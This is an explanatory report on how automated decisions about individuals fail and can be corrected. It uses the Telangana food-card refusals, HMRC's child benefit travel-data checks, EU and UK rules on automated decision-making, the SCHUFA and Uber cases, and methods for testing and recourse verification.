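# Human review, complaints and audits of automated decisions about individuals

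## Why automated decisions fail some individuals, and how a case can be looked at again

An automated decision is one that software makes about a person without meaningful human involvement. Welfare agencies use such decisions to refuse benefits, employers to reject job applicants, insurers to deny claims, and banks and online platforms to close accounts. The software may apply fixed rules, or it may use a statistical model to estimate something that isn't yet known, such as whether a borrower will repay. It works from a limited set of recorded facts, so some people get a decision that a well-informed official would not have made. Such a case can be reopened in several ways. The most familiar is human review, in which a person reconsiders the decision at the request of whoever it affects (UK law calls this human intervention).

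### A refused food card

In 2021 the government of Telangana, a state in southern India, refused a food security card to the family of Bismillah Bee, who lives with 12 relatives in three rooms in a Hyderabad slum. The card lets a poor household buy rice for one rupee a kilogram, when the market price is about 40 rupees. In the Pulitzer Center's *How an Algorithm Denied Food to Thousands of Poor in India’s Telangana* (2024), reporters working with Al Jazeera traced the refusal to an algorithm.

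Telangana excludes any family that owns a four-wheeled vehicle. To check, officials use Samagra Vedika, software that searches as many as 30 government databases for entries about an applicant. Because offices record names and addresses differently, the software has to estimate which entries belong to the same person. It tags the applicant as ineligible if a close enough match has an entry that breaks one of the criteria. The software matched Bee's husband, Syed Ali, who pulled a rickshaw, to Syed Hyder Ali, who owned a car.

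An official still made the formal decision and could go against the software by giving reasons and evidence, but the officials followed it. Bee told the reporters that nobody came to the house. The Hans India, an Indian newspaper, reported a local charity's finding that officials had turned down many other applicants without the necessary checks. With the same charity's help, Bee tracked down the car's registration number and its real owner. The officials agreed that the match was wrong, but then refused her again on the grounds that the family's income was over the limit. According to the reporters, it was not. She was still waiting for a card when the investigation appeared in January 2024.

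Officials had the final say in Bee's case, but a process can still be automated in effect. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) says this happens when operators accept an output mainly because a machine produced it. It attributes this to automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output even when it is contrary to the available evidence. Bee's first refusal fits that description well. The second is harder to blame on software, because by then people had looked at her evidence and accepted it.

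Bee's case was one of many. In April 2022 India's Supreme Court ordered the state to verify in the field some 1.9 million cards that it had cancelled since 2016. The judges said the state should have been more cautious, The News Minute reported. By that July officials had processed 205,734 requests for a fresh check and approved 15,471 (7.5%). The government had said that the software links a vehicle or house to the wrong person less than 5% of the time. The 7.5% is a poor estimate of that error rate, because households chose whether to ask for the check and the state had cancelled cards for many reasons besides cars. But the 15,471 approvals do mean that thousands of families had a good claim to food they were not getting.

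### Three kinds of failure

Bee's first refusal was based on a **wrong record** that listed a car her family did not own. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) gives almost the same example, in which the public records belong to somebody else with the same name, and points out that the person affected usually cannot see the mistake. A British case ended sooner. In 2025 HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, which also pays child benefit, stopped payments to parents recorded in travel data as having left the country. It told Tina Pearson, a single mother in Yorkshire who has no passport, that she had moved to Spain. HMRC restored her payments a week after she got in touch, according to The Detail's *63% of parents wrongly targeted in HMRC child benefit fraud crackdown*.

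A **missing fact** is a different problem, because every entry in the file may be true. Simon Pilbrow flew from Heathrow to Vienna with his family in 2023 for a five-day holiday and flew back. HMRC wrote to him two years later that it had no record of his return, stopped his child benefit and asked him to complete a 12-page form, as he told reporters for The Detail's *HMRC ‘urgently reviewing’ flawed benefit crackdown as families impacted across the UK*. The reasons for such gaps were mundane. Airlines supply passenger details before travel, so the data show intended journeys, and people who flew out of Northern Ireland and came home through Ireland crossed a land border where no airline recorded them, as the National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) explains. (HMRC was suspending payments already in progress, and its staff handled the enquiries,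 but a data match picked out the families.)

Statistical models can fail in the same way. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, imagine a vegan patient for whom a hospital's model predicts chronic fatigue because vegan diets tend to be low in iron. But the patient has thalassemia, a blood disorder in which people tend to have too much iron. Even if the model is right about most vegans, its prediction is likely to be wrong for him.

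In practice, these failures differ in how they are found. Showing people their own file will reveal most wrong records. It is much less help in finding a missing fact, which comes out only if someone asks an open question or the person happens to know that the fact matters.

The remaining kind of failure is the **unjust result**, where the file is accurate and complete and the software applies the rule correctly, but the outcome is still unfair. Suppose a family in Telangana really does own a van, but it is a wreck that they can neither drive nor sell. The rule presumably exists because a family with a vehicle is unlikely to be poor, but it excludes this family even though they are poor.

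The classic account of this failure is Aristotle's chapter *Of equity*, written some 2,300 years ago in book 5 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*. Aristotle argues that equity is itself a kind of justice, and that it improves only on justice according to law. Lawgivers have to write in general terms, but on some matters no general statement is correct, so they settle for what holds in most cases, knowing there will be exceptions. Aristotle attributes this defect to "the nature of the subject-matter", since human affairs vary too much, and not to the law or its author. When an exception turns up, the right course is to fill the gap as the lawgiver would have done "if the case had occurred to him". He compares this to the leaden rule that builders on Lesbos used, a measuring strip soft enough to bend to the outline of each stone.

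Aristotle's test requires officials to consider what the author of the rule would have provided for the family with the wrecked van, rather than follow their own sympathies. Even so, the case against discretion is serious. Jayesh Ranjan, the senior official in charge of information technology in Telangana, defended Samagra Vedika by arguing that the earlier in-person visits depended on officials' discretion, which was opaque and led to corruption. Two honest reviewers can also disagree about what a legislature would have wanted. Requiring written reasons for each exception helps with both problems but doesn't fully solve either.

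Technical work on challenging decisions mostly omits this third failure. Freiesleben and colleagues omit it deliberately. In their model, an organisation wants to know something about a person that it cannot observe, estimates the probability from recorded features, and decides by whether the estimate passes a threshold. A person can then argue that the features are wrong, that the estimate is unreliable, or that further evidence would change the answer. These arguments all rely on the organisation's own standards, so it cannot easily dismiss them in a negotiation. The family with the van is questioning the standard itself, and needs someone with authority to depart from it.

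### Which mechanism can correct which failure

An organisation can catch a bad decision before it takes effect by testing the system on unusual cases and by sending doubtful cases to a member of staff. Unusual cases are those of people whose circumstances the rules, data or tests did not cover. The staff member's role at this stage is called human involvement, whereas human review comes after the decision takes effect.

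In a 2024 pilot, experienced HMRC staff compared the travel matches with payroll records before contacting anyone, which removed 12% of the matches. For the wider rollout in 2025, HMRC had to rely on temporary staff, judged the check too difficult for them, and moved it to the end of the process. As a result, parents with a job in Britain lost their payments first and had to prove they were eligible afterwards. The National Audit Office calculated that in 59% of the matches investigated in the rollout, HMRC either confirmed that the person was eligible or dropped the case after looking at payroll records. The figure for the pilot was 46%, although other changes between the two stages make the comparison rough.

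Automated systems rely on some sign of a problem in the data to refer a case to a person, so a false entry that looks ordinary does not trigger a referral. The EDPS gives the example of a welfare system that alerts a member of staff when income records conflict with what the applicant declared. It warns against assuming that systems will refer unusual cases to staff unless someone has designed them to.

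The person can ask the organisation to review its decision. If that fails, they may be able to take the case to an independent outside body, such as a tribunal, court, ombudsman, regulator or certified dispute body. Both routes depend on someone coming forward. An audit is a planned examination of decided cases chosen by the examiner, so it can include people who never complained. The table shows what each mechanism needs to correct each kind of failure.

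| Mechanism | Wrong record | Missing fact | Unjust result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing and routing | Two sources must conflict | The gap must leave a trace in the data | Testers must have thought of such a case |
| Review on request | The person must be able to see the record and dispute it | The reviewer must accept new evidence | The reviewer must have power to depart from the rule |
| Outside body | It must be able to order a correction | It must hear evidence, beyond checking procedure | It must have power over the outcome or the rule |
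| Audit | The examiner must compare the file with other sources | The examiner must contact the person or make enquiries | Someone else must act on the pattern that the examiner finds |

Winning does not guarantee a remedy, either. Maher Bee, another Hyderabad woman whom the software had wrongly linked to a car, went to the High Court of Telangana. In November 2023 the court said she was eligible for a card whenever the state next issued new ones.

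### Running the data again and deciding afresh

The easiest response to a complaint is to run the case through the system again. With the same software and data, this normally gives the same answer, so it tests very little. It becomes useful once someone has corrected the data. Huang and Grote describe a mortgage applicant whom a bank turns down because its figure for her debt-to-income ratio is out of date. They propose confirming the record with her directly and then rerunning the application.

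Rerunning a case with other models can also be informative. Developers can usually build many models that are equally accurate overall but disagree about particular people. Suppose 30 of 100 such models would accept an applicant and 70 would refuse her. Whichever decision her data support, at least 30 of the models are wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that organisations should tell people about such disagreement, because it gives them grounds to challenge a decision even when every recorded fact is right.

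Rerunning the system cannot account for a missing fact, because the system has no input for it. That requires a fresh review, which decides the case anew on all the evidence, including what the system never had. Freiesleben and colleagues compare such a review to a student answering an accusation of cheating by showing the professor her drafts and notes. They support fresh review with a result from decision theory: when information takes almost no time or money to obtain, considering more of it cannot make a decision worse in expectation. The result assumes a decision-maker who makes the best possible use of the evidence. Human reviewers fall short of that, and their time is expensive, so in practice the benefits of a fresh review have to justify the expense. But when a case depends on a missing fact, a rerun is a hollow review, one that takes place on paper but has little chance of changing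 a wrong decision.

In Bismillah Bee's case, officials accepted new evidence about the car but did not decide the case afresh. In a fresh review, they would have examined the income figure before relying on it and considered whether she qualified on other grounds, such as being a woman over 60.

Huang and Grote distinguish evidence strong enough to trigger a review from evidence strong enough to overturn the decision, and they hold that a serious possibility of error is enough to trigger a review. Bee had to find the owner of a stranger's car before the officials would concede anything. Most people could not do that, and an organisation that demands proof before it will review a case will mostly hear from people who have help.

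### Two reasons for looking again

Review corrects errors, but an organisation also owes people a hearing even when the result will stand. The UK Supreme Court relied on both reasons in a case about prisoners whom the Parole Board had refused release or a move to open prison after reading their papers. The court ruled unanimously that the Board had acted unfairly by not offering them oral hearings, according to the UKSC Blog's *Osborn v The Parole Board* (2013). Lord Reed accepted that fair procedures tend to produce better decisions because the decision-maker receives all the relevant information and tests it. He added that they respect the dignity of the person concerned, who is likely to feel a "sense of injustice" without a say, as Administrative Law Matters' *The Basis of Fairness in Administrative Law* recounts. *Osborn* concerned liberty and decisions made by people. Its reasoning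 does not depend on whether a person or software made the decision, but how far the law gives similar rights to someone whom software has refused a benefit depends on legislation and later cases.

The two reasons lead to different designs for a review. If only errors matter, the organisation should concentrate on cases where errors are likely, turn away hopeless requests, and correct what it can without involving the people affected. HMRC did some of this in the autumn of 2025, when it ran a simplified payroll check on the parents whose payments it had suspended. It told the National Audit Office that by mid-November it had automatically restored payments to about 40% of those who proved eligible. These parents had no hearing, but for a parent short of money, a quick payment was surely worth more than a hearing.

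If people have a claim to be heard, their chance of success cannot be the only test of whether they get a hearing. A comment on the UKSC Blog drew this lesson from *Osborn*, saying that the Parole Board should no longer look merely at whether a prisoner has a realistic chance of release or transfer. A person with such a claim needs to speak to someone who listens, can give reasons and has the power to change the outcome. An audit, or a correction made without speaking to the person, does not meet that need.

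Hearing people takes staff time and can lead to wrong decisions. HMRC also let parents confirm by telephone that they were eligible, without further documents. It confirmed 38% of investigated matches as ineligible, down from 54% in the pilot, and attributes the drop to this change. Some of those callers may have been ineligible but persuaded HMRC otherwise. Lord Reed answered the general complaint about expense by arguing that a procedure which improves decisions costs less in the end than it first appears to. That justifies the hearings that change a decision. The rest need the argument from dignity, and an organisation has to decide how much to spend on them.

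### An invented benefits agency

An invented agency makes it easier to compare the mechanisms in figures. It issues 20,000 automated refusals a year, of which 2,000 are wrong, meaning that they would not stand if someone properly applied the law to all the facts. Both numbers are assumptions. The 2,000 include refusals based on wrong records or missing facts, and unjust refusals where the law leaves room for an exception. A harsh refusal that the law strictly requires does not count, however strong the case for changing the law. The agency does not know which refusals are wrong, and many of the people wrongly refused do not know that theirs was.

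## Which decisions carry a right to human review

Anyone the invented agency refuses can ask it to reconsider. Whether it must do so depends on where it is. In Europe, the rules are mostly in data protection law. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), has restricted automated decisions since 2018. The UK kept the regulation when it left the EU, but Parliament rewrote the part on automated decisions in 2025.

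Under both versions, a person has a right to human review only if the organisation made a decision about them, the decision had a significant effect, and no human was meaningfully involved in making it.

### Applying the test

UK data protection law does not define "decision". The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, interprets the word broadly in its draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). Under this guidance, a decision is a conclusion, reached after some consideration or analysis, that may influence what happens to someone or engage their rights. A lettings platform makes a decision if its software analyses a person's rental history, landlord ratings and payment behaviour and then blocks a lease. A payment system does not make a decision when it rejects a type of card that the business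 chose in advance not to accept, because it only applies the business's decision.

This distinction is hard to apply to benefits. Many refusals follow from a rule that people wrote in advance, such as Telangana's rule on vehicles, and an agency could argue that its software only applies the rule. That argument is weak if the software has to estimate which records belong to the applicant, since that is clearly an analysis of personal information, but it is stronger if the software only compares a declared income with a fixed limit. ICO's benefits example doesn't resolve the question, because it involves profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. But ICO lists the refusal of a benefit among decisions with a legal effect, so it probably does not intend to exclude simple refusals. If it did, people with an unjust result would be among the first to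 lose the right to human review, because their complaint is about the rule.

Significance is usually easier to judge. A decision is significant if it has a legal effect, as a fine or licence refusal does, or a similarly serious effect on someone's life. ICO gives automatic refusal of online credit as an example, and says freezing a bank account on suspicion of fraud can also qualify. A streaming service's recommendations normally do not. The same decision may affect some people greatly and others hardly at all. ICO says an organisation that can't confidently tell these groups apart should apply the safeguards to everyone. All 20,000 of the invented agency's refusals count as significant.

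Most disputes are about whether a human was involved enough in the decision. In the ICO's view, human involvement counts only if someone with the authority and knowledge to change the result considers the case before the organisation applies the decision. Entering the data doesn't count, and neither does designing the software, because the designers finish their work long before anyone's case is decided. The ICO does count a manager who reviews an employee's clocking-in records and then decides to issue a warning for lateness.

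Spot checks fail the test because it applies to each decision separately. Suppose the invented agency's officers carefully examine one refusal in 20 before it goes out. They see 1,000 refusals a year, and the other 19,000 remain automated decisions because nobody looked at them first. A bank's credit limits are also automated decisions if staff look at them only when a customer challenges them, because a later review is a safeguard and does not turn an automated decision into a human one.

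The guidance was still a draft in June 2026, after ICO (2026) consulted on it from 31 March to 29 May. The ICO says in *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) that it will withdraw the previous version once it has finished the new one.

### The EU's prohibition and its exceptions

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. The Dutch regulator enforces this as a prohibition, although it is worded like a right that someone has to claim. Thomas Helbing's *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, a legal commentary, also interprets it as a prohibition.

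An organisation may still leave such a decision to software if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person has explicitly consented, or if EU or national law authorises it. Tighter conditions apply if the decision uses sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin. An organisation that relies on contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

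Article 22 treats decisions authorised by legislation differently. The legislation must contain "suitable measures" to protect people, but the article does not specify them. Recital 71, in the regulation's preamble, says that the safeguards should include human intervention in any case. A preamble helps courts to interpret a law, but it doesn't create rights by itself. This matters for benefits because a public agency is likely to rely on legislation rather than on contract or consent. If the invented agency were in an EU country, an applicant might have to check the national benefits statute to find out whether anyone had to review the refusal.

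### Scores that other organisations rely on

Organisations often divide a decision, so that one calculates a score and another acts on it. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered this arrangement in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA is a private German company that scores people on how likely they are to repay a loan. A lender had refused a loan to a woman, whom the court calls OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA.

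OQ asked SCHUFA for its data about her and asked it to erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but it withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It said that it only supplied information to its business partners, who made the decisions. The data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse refused to order SCHUFA to do more. OQ appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether calculating a score could itself be an automated decision.

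The Wiesbaden court pointed out that if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to give OQ the further information about the score that the GDPR requires for automated decisions. The lender could not give it to her either, because SCHUFA had never passed it on.

The CJEU agreed that this would leave a gap in protection and make Article 22 easy to get around. It noted that a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases", according to Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*. The court therefore held that producing a score is an automated decision when another organisation "draws strongly" on it to make, carry out or end a contract with the person. It interpreted "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a calculation, according to the law firm Noerr's *ECJ judgment on SCHUFA score*.

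After this ruling, Article 22 may still apply even if a bank employee approves each refusal, because the credit agency may already have made the automated decision. But it is unclear how much reliance counts as "strong". A bank that rejects nearly everyone below a certain score is clearly covered. One that weighs the score against salary, savings and past dealings with the customer may not be, and the credit agency may not know which kind of bank it is supplying.

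The right to human intervention also applies against the organisation that made the decision, here the credit agency. Its staff can remove somebody else's debt from the customer's record, but they can't grant the loan, so the customer still has to persuade the bank to look at the corrected score.

According to Michalsons, a law firm, the CJEU left the court in Wiesbaden to decide whether a German exemption permits credit scoring based solely on an automated decision. The Wiesbaden judges had already expressed serious doubts about the German provision, which regulates the use of scores but not their creation. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) reports that in September 2025 Austria's regulator ruled automated credit scoring indicators unlawful under Article 22, and that two months later a German administrative court ordered SCHUFA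 to explain individual scores.

### The UK's permission with safeguards

The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 in the UK with Articles 22A to 22D. These have been in force since 5 February 2026 and do not apply retroactively (Erskine-Fox, 2026, *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*). The government called the result a "more permissive framework" (quoted in Wiggin, *Automated Decision-Making*).

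Article 22A defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in making it. Anyone judging whether the involvement is meaningful must consider how far the decision depends on profiling. The ICO explains that profiling is often so complex that human reviewers struggle to explain or challenge the result.

Article 22B keeps two restrictions. First, an organisation may base a significant automated decision on sensitive data only with explicit consent, or where a contract or the law provides a ground for it and there is also a substantial public interest. This would affect the invented agency if it decided disability claims from medical records. Second, organisations may not base such decisions on "recognised legitimate interests", a set of purposes that the law approves in advance. They may still rely on ordinary legitimate interests, but must then assess the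 effect on people's rights. Organisations in the EU cannot rely on ordinary legitimate interests for such decisions, according to Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026).

Under Article 22C, an organisation that makes a significant automated decision using someone's personal data must tell the person about it and enable them to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the decision. These duties apply whatever the organisation's legal basis. On this point the UK's looser regime is clearer for a benefits applicant than the EU's, because the right does not depend on the wording of a separate benefits statute.

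| | EU: Article 22 | UK: Articles 22A to 22D |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Significant automated decisions are prohibited | They are permitted with safeguards |
| Available grounds | Contract, explicit consent or authorising law | Any lawful basis except recognised legitimate interests, with extra conditions for sensitive data |
| Source of the right to human review | The GDPR for contract and consent; otherwise the authorising law | Article 22C in every case |

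Article 22D lets a minister change the boundaries of the right to review by regulations, which Parliament must approve. The regulations may add to the safeguards, specify which effects are significant, and specify cases in which human involvement does or does not count as meaningful. A minister could use this last power to rule out token approvals, or to declare that some light form of approval is enough. In the latter case, the people affected would lose the right to review without any change to Article 22C.

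### Prohibition or permission

The ICO described the UK reform as a move from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards", according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* (2026).

One argument for prohibition is based on human dignity. Thomas Helbing explains Article 22 as protection against becoming the "mere object of a machine decision". On this view, software that decides correctly can still wrong someone if no person considers their case, which resembles Lord Reed's argument for oral hearings in *Osborn*. A more practical argument is that a person who reviews a decision before it takes effect can prevent harm. The parents whose child benefit HMRC suspended would still have lost money first, even with a right to challenge the decision.

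People also need to know about a right of challenge to use it. PPC Land reports a survey by the Dutch regulator in which almost 40% of people in the Netherlands were unaware that they could ask for a human to step in after an automated decision. This counts against the UK's approach in particular, but it is also a problem for the EU's exceptions, which depend on the same right.

The case for permitting automated decisions is that they can be faster and more consistent. ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft assessment of the guidance's likely effects, lists these benefits along with better fraud detection. Speed matters to applicants who qualify for a benefit, because they would rather have the money sooner than wait for an official to confirm the decision. The assessment also argues that legal uncertainty discourages organisations from using the technology,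 and cites a survey in which 34% of larger UK firms named regulatory compliance as one of the main obstacles to adopting AI. That figure concerns AI in general, so it is weak evidence that Article 22 discouraged organisations from automating decisions. The assessment also reports that 91% of UK adults have concerns about computers making important decisions without human input.

The two approaches are closer than they sound for public agencies, because an EU country can authorise automated refusals by legislation. They differ more for a private company that has neither a contractual need to automate nor the person's consent. In the EU, a human at such a company must consider each significant decision before it is made, while in the UK the company can act first and offer a review later. The EU prohibition gives the company a reason to hire someone just to click "approve". UK law weakens that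 incentive but does not remove it, because a company can still avoid the cost of the safeguards if its decisions count as human.

### The fine on Uber

The Dutch Data Protection Authority fined Uber €824.99 million in August 2026 for letting software suspend and remove drivers. It would be the second-largest fine yet under the GDPR, according to Sterling's Reuters report, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*.

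The case began in 2020, when the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation, complained to the CNIL, the French data protection regulator, on behalf of more than 170 drivers. The Ligue added to the complaint in 2021. The Dutch authority took over the investigation because Uber has its main European establishment in the Netherlands (CNIL, *Automated decisions*, 2026). The same complaint had already led to fines of €10 million in 2023 for failing to inform drivers and €290 million in 2024 for transferring their data outside the EU.

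The new decision covers the years 2018 to 2022, when Uber's software monitored drivers' behaviour and customer ratings. It suspended drivers it flagged for suspected fraud, for instance because they seemed to have taken detours to increase the fare or accepted trips they did not intend to complete. It also suspended drivers with low ratings and, the authority found, permanently removed some of them. CNIL says there was a "complete absence of human intervention". The effect was significant, since drivers with blocked accounts could not take rides or earn money from them. Hunton's *Dutch DPA Fines Uber Over Automated Decisions Affecting Drivers* (2026) reports that the authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about the automated decisions.

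Uber disputes an important part of this. It told Reuters that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, that it did not permanently remove those drivers without human review, and that it had never automated permanent deactivations. *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers' rights* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports a weaker denial, that Uber "no longer" removed drivers permanently by software alone, which would imply that it once did. Gore-Langton relies on Reuters for Uber's response, so Sterling's Reuters report is probably the better source for what the company claimed. WPXI's *Uber fined nearly $1 billion by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions* quotes a written statement from Uber that the authority examined "historic policies that were discontinued years ago". The authority agrees that Uber has since changed its practices.

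Even if Uber proves that people made every permanent decision, the finding about temporary suspensions remains. Uber would then have to argue that a short suspension has no significant effect, or that one of the exceptions applied. The first argument would be difficult to make to a driver who depends on the platform for a living.

Uber also calls the fine disproportionate, and points out that it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. But that figure excludes other years and drivers the software suspended for suspected fraud. The authority based the fine on Uber's worldwide turnover, about €44.5 billion in 2025. PPC Land calculates that the fine is 1.85% of this turnover, compared with a legal maximum of 4%.

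Uber has appealed, which could take several years (Newman, 2026, *Uber fined €825m by Dutch privacy watchdog over driver deactivations*). The outcome is uncertain. PPC Land cites an analysis that found nearly 40% of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines announced so far had been annulled or were under legal challenge. PersonalData.io, a Swiss digital rights group that helped the French drivers request their data, is preparing a class action for compensation.

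Mills & Reeve, a British law firm, warns companies not to assume that Uber's process would have been legal in the UK. Under Article 22C, Uber could have let software suspend a driver, but it would have had to tell the driver about the decision and provide a way to reach a human reviewer. If the Dutch findings about information are right, Uber would probably have failed to meet the first requirement.

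EU law may move closer to the UK's. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus, which was still a proposal in August 2026. PPC Land reports that the package would turn Article 22 from an individual right into a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. It would also state that an organisation may leave a decision to software even if a human could have made it. At present, if a company claims that automation is "necessary" for a contract, people can object that an employee could have made the decision. The amendment would largely remove that objection, and Uber might have had a better defence under it.

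### How a nominal human step removes the right

Because the right to review depends on the absence of meaningful human involvement, an organisation can try to avoid it by adding a person to the process. Suppose the invented agency employs a clerk to approve its 20,000 refusals, at one minute each. This would take about 333 hours, or nine weeks of full-time work. If a proper review takes an hour, the agency would save staff time by using the clerk if it expected even 2% of the people it refused to request a review. If the clerk's approval counted as meaningful involvement, none of the 20,000 people, including the 2,000 whom the agency wrongly refused, would have a right to review under data protection law.

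According to an article in the National Law Review, routine approval of a system's recommendation is unlikely to count as human involvement. The Dutch authority took a similar position in a draft of March 2025. But an applicant who receives a letter signed by an official can't tell whether the official spent an hour on the case or a few seconds. The ICO wants organisations to record how the human was involved, which would help if the applicant or a regulator could see the record.

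In practice, organisations decide for themselves how to classify their systems. In 2024, only 1% of UK businesses handling digitised personal data, and 10% of large ones, reported using automated decision-making. In its draft assessment, the ICO notes that many organisations describe their systems as "decision support" instead, and infers that true automated decision-making is rare because many systems retain some human involvement. This inference is too generous because that involvement may not be meaningful, and the ICO itself reports that oversight varies widely.

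Strangely, the rules also make human review harder to get when a human was involved in the original decision. A person refused by software alone can insist on human review, but someone refused after a token check must first show that the check was token, using evidence that the organisation holds. If an official considered the case properly but made a mistake, these articles give the applicant no right to another review, so any right of appeal has to come from other law. Under European rules, Bismillah Bee would first have had to argue that the officials had merely followed the software.

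The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* sets a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process lacks "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision", so an opportunity that nobody uses would apparently be enough to avoid the rule. For the police and other law enforcement bodies, the Act uses the stricter test of meaningful human involvement. These bodies may withhold the usual safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation, but they must then reconsider the decision themselves, with meaningful human involvement. Article 22C requires only "human intervention" for everyone else, and does not specify how thorough it must be.

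Uber's appeal may clarify which decisions carry a right to human review in the EU. According to Mondaq's *A New Sanction Against Uber Based On Automated Decision-Making*, the Dutch authority said that any human review must be able to change the outcome, and that Uber's could not. The CNIL's summary mentions no human role, so it is unclear how much of the case concerns nominal review. IO+'s *Uber fined €825M* (2026) predicts a dispute over when a system's recommendation effectively becomes the decision.

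Two newer EU laws depend less on whether a decision was solely automated. The Platform Work Directive, which covers people who work through apps such as Uber's, limits automated deactivation, but member states were still writing it into national law in August 2026, according to IO+. The AI Act imposes duties on "high-risk" systems, which may include those employers use for recruitment, performance evaluation, task allocation or discipline. These duties may apply even where a human formally makes the final decision, according to the National Law Review. The person overseeing the system must be able to understand its output and, where appropriate, override it. After a postponement, the requirements for these systems apply from 2 December 2027. Until then, if software screens out a job applicant and a manager approves the rejection, the applicant has to rely mainly on Article 22 and argue that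 the approval was not meaningful.

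## Finding unusual cases through testing and routing

Many people whom the invented agency wrongly refuses will never ask for a review. Staff can find some of them sooner by testing the software on the kinds of people it is likely to misjudge and, once it is running, by sending doubtful cases to an official.

### Building test cases

A test case is a set of facts about an applicant, together with the decision the law requires. Staff run the facts through the software and compare its decision with the required one. Testing a random batch of old applications is not enough, because the batch may not include rare circumstances. If one applicant in 2,000 has a particular circumstance, there is a 61% chance that a batch of 1,000 applications includes nobody who has it. Even if the batch includes one such person, a mistake about them lowers the measured accuracy by only a tenth of a percentage point.

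Past complaints are the easiest place to start. A complaint that the agency upheld supplies both unusual facts and the right answer. But people who complain have noticed that something is wrong and have time to pursue it, so a test set made only of complaints will miss those who gave up. Caseworkers can supply some of the missing cases, because they hear about circumstances that never lead to a complaint. For example, HMRC staff who dealt with families in Northern Ireland could probably have predicted the gap that the land border left in the travel data. A good question to ask caseworkers is when they last had to work around the normal procedure to reach a sensible result.

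Testers then have to invent applicants with combinations of facts that nobody has met yet. They can't try every combination, since a form with 20 yes-or-no questions has over a million possible sets of answers, but they can try every pair of answers. There are 760 pairs, each invented applicant covers 190 of them, and eight well-chosen applicants can cover them all. This catches software that handles students and carers correctly but fails when a student is also a carer. It can miss mistakes that occur only when three unusual facts combine, so testers should add those combinations wherever caseworkers suspect trouble. For software that matches records, as Samagra Vedika does in Telangana, the test cases should include pairs of people, such as two men with similar names, only one of whom owns a car.

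Someone with authority to interpret the law should write down the right decision before anyone runs the test. Otherwise testers may see the software's answer first and find it reasonable. This matters most for unjust results, which only a person who understands the rule's purpose can recognise.

### People who cannot get approved whatever they do

A statistical model may refuse some people whatever they do. In *Prediction without Preclusion*, Kothari, Kulynych and colleagues (2023) developed a check for this called recourse verification. A person has recourse if they can get a different decision by changing something about themselves. The check starts with rules for how each recorded fact can change. For example, age can only rise, and a person who adds two years to their account history also gets two years older. A program then lists every combination of facts that the person could reach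 and runs the model on each one. If the model refuses them all, the person has no recourse.

Their simplest example is a lender that knows only two things about 150 people.

| Applied before | Aged 60 or over | Would repay | Would not repay | Most accurate decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 25 | 10 | Approve |
| No | Yes | 25 | 11 | Approve |
| Yes | No | 25 | 12 | Approve |
| Yes | Yes | 15 | 27 | Refuse |

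The 42 people in the last row can't become younger or turn back into first-time applicants, so this lender will never approve them, including the 15 who would have repaid. The lender won't learn from experience that it was wrong about those 15, because it finds out whether people repay only if it lends to them.

On three sets of real consumer credit data, Kothari and colleagues found that between 0.2% and 31.3% of refused applicants had no recourse, depending on the data and the type of model. On data from the credit-scoring company FICO, two types of model were almost equally accurate, but one left 22.3% of refused applicants without recourse and the other 31.3%. A lender could reduce that share with little effect on accuracy by choosing the first. But the second type did far better on another dataset, so a lender has to run the check on its own models.

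The results also depend on correctly describing what people can change. With only simple constraints on the FICO data, about 99% of applicants refused by one model appeared to have recourse, but the true figure was 78%. Even the full constraints include only limits that apply to everyone, and individuals face others. Kothari and colleagues therefore recommend using the check to identify models that leave people without recourse, not to certify that a model is safe.

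Listing every combination is impossible when facts such as income can take any value. *Responsiveness Verification* (Cheon, Stewart and colleagues, 2025) instead tests a random sample of the changes a person could make. If 10% of those changes would lead to approval, the chance that 29 random ones all fail is 0.9 to the power of 29, or just under 5%. So if all 29 fail, the tester can be fairly confident that fewer than 10% would succeed. Lowering that limit to 1% takes 299 changes. Someone with one very narrow route to approval could still appear to have none.

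Cheon and colleagues tried this on records of 29,400 defendants from New York State, using a model that predicts whether someone will be rearrested within three years of release. To find people for whom criminal history made no difference, they tested hypothetical changes in which each person's criminal history could shrink to nothing and their participation in prison programmes could increase. The prediction stayed the same for 17.3% of the people predicted to be rearrested, mainly because of their age at release and a record of drug abuse.

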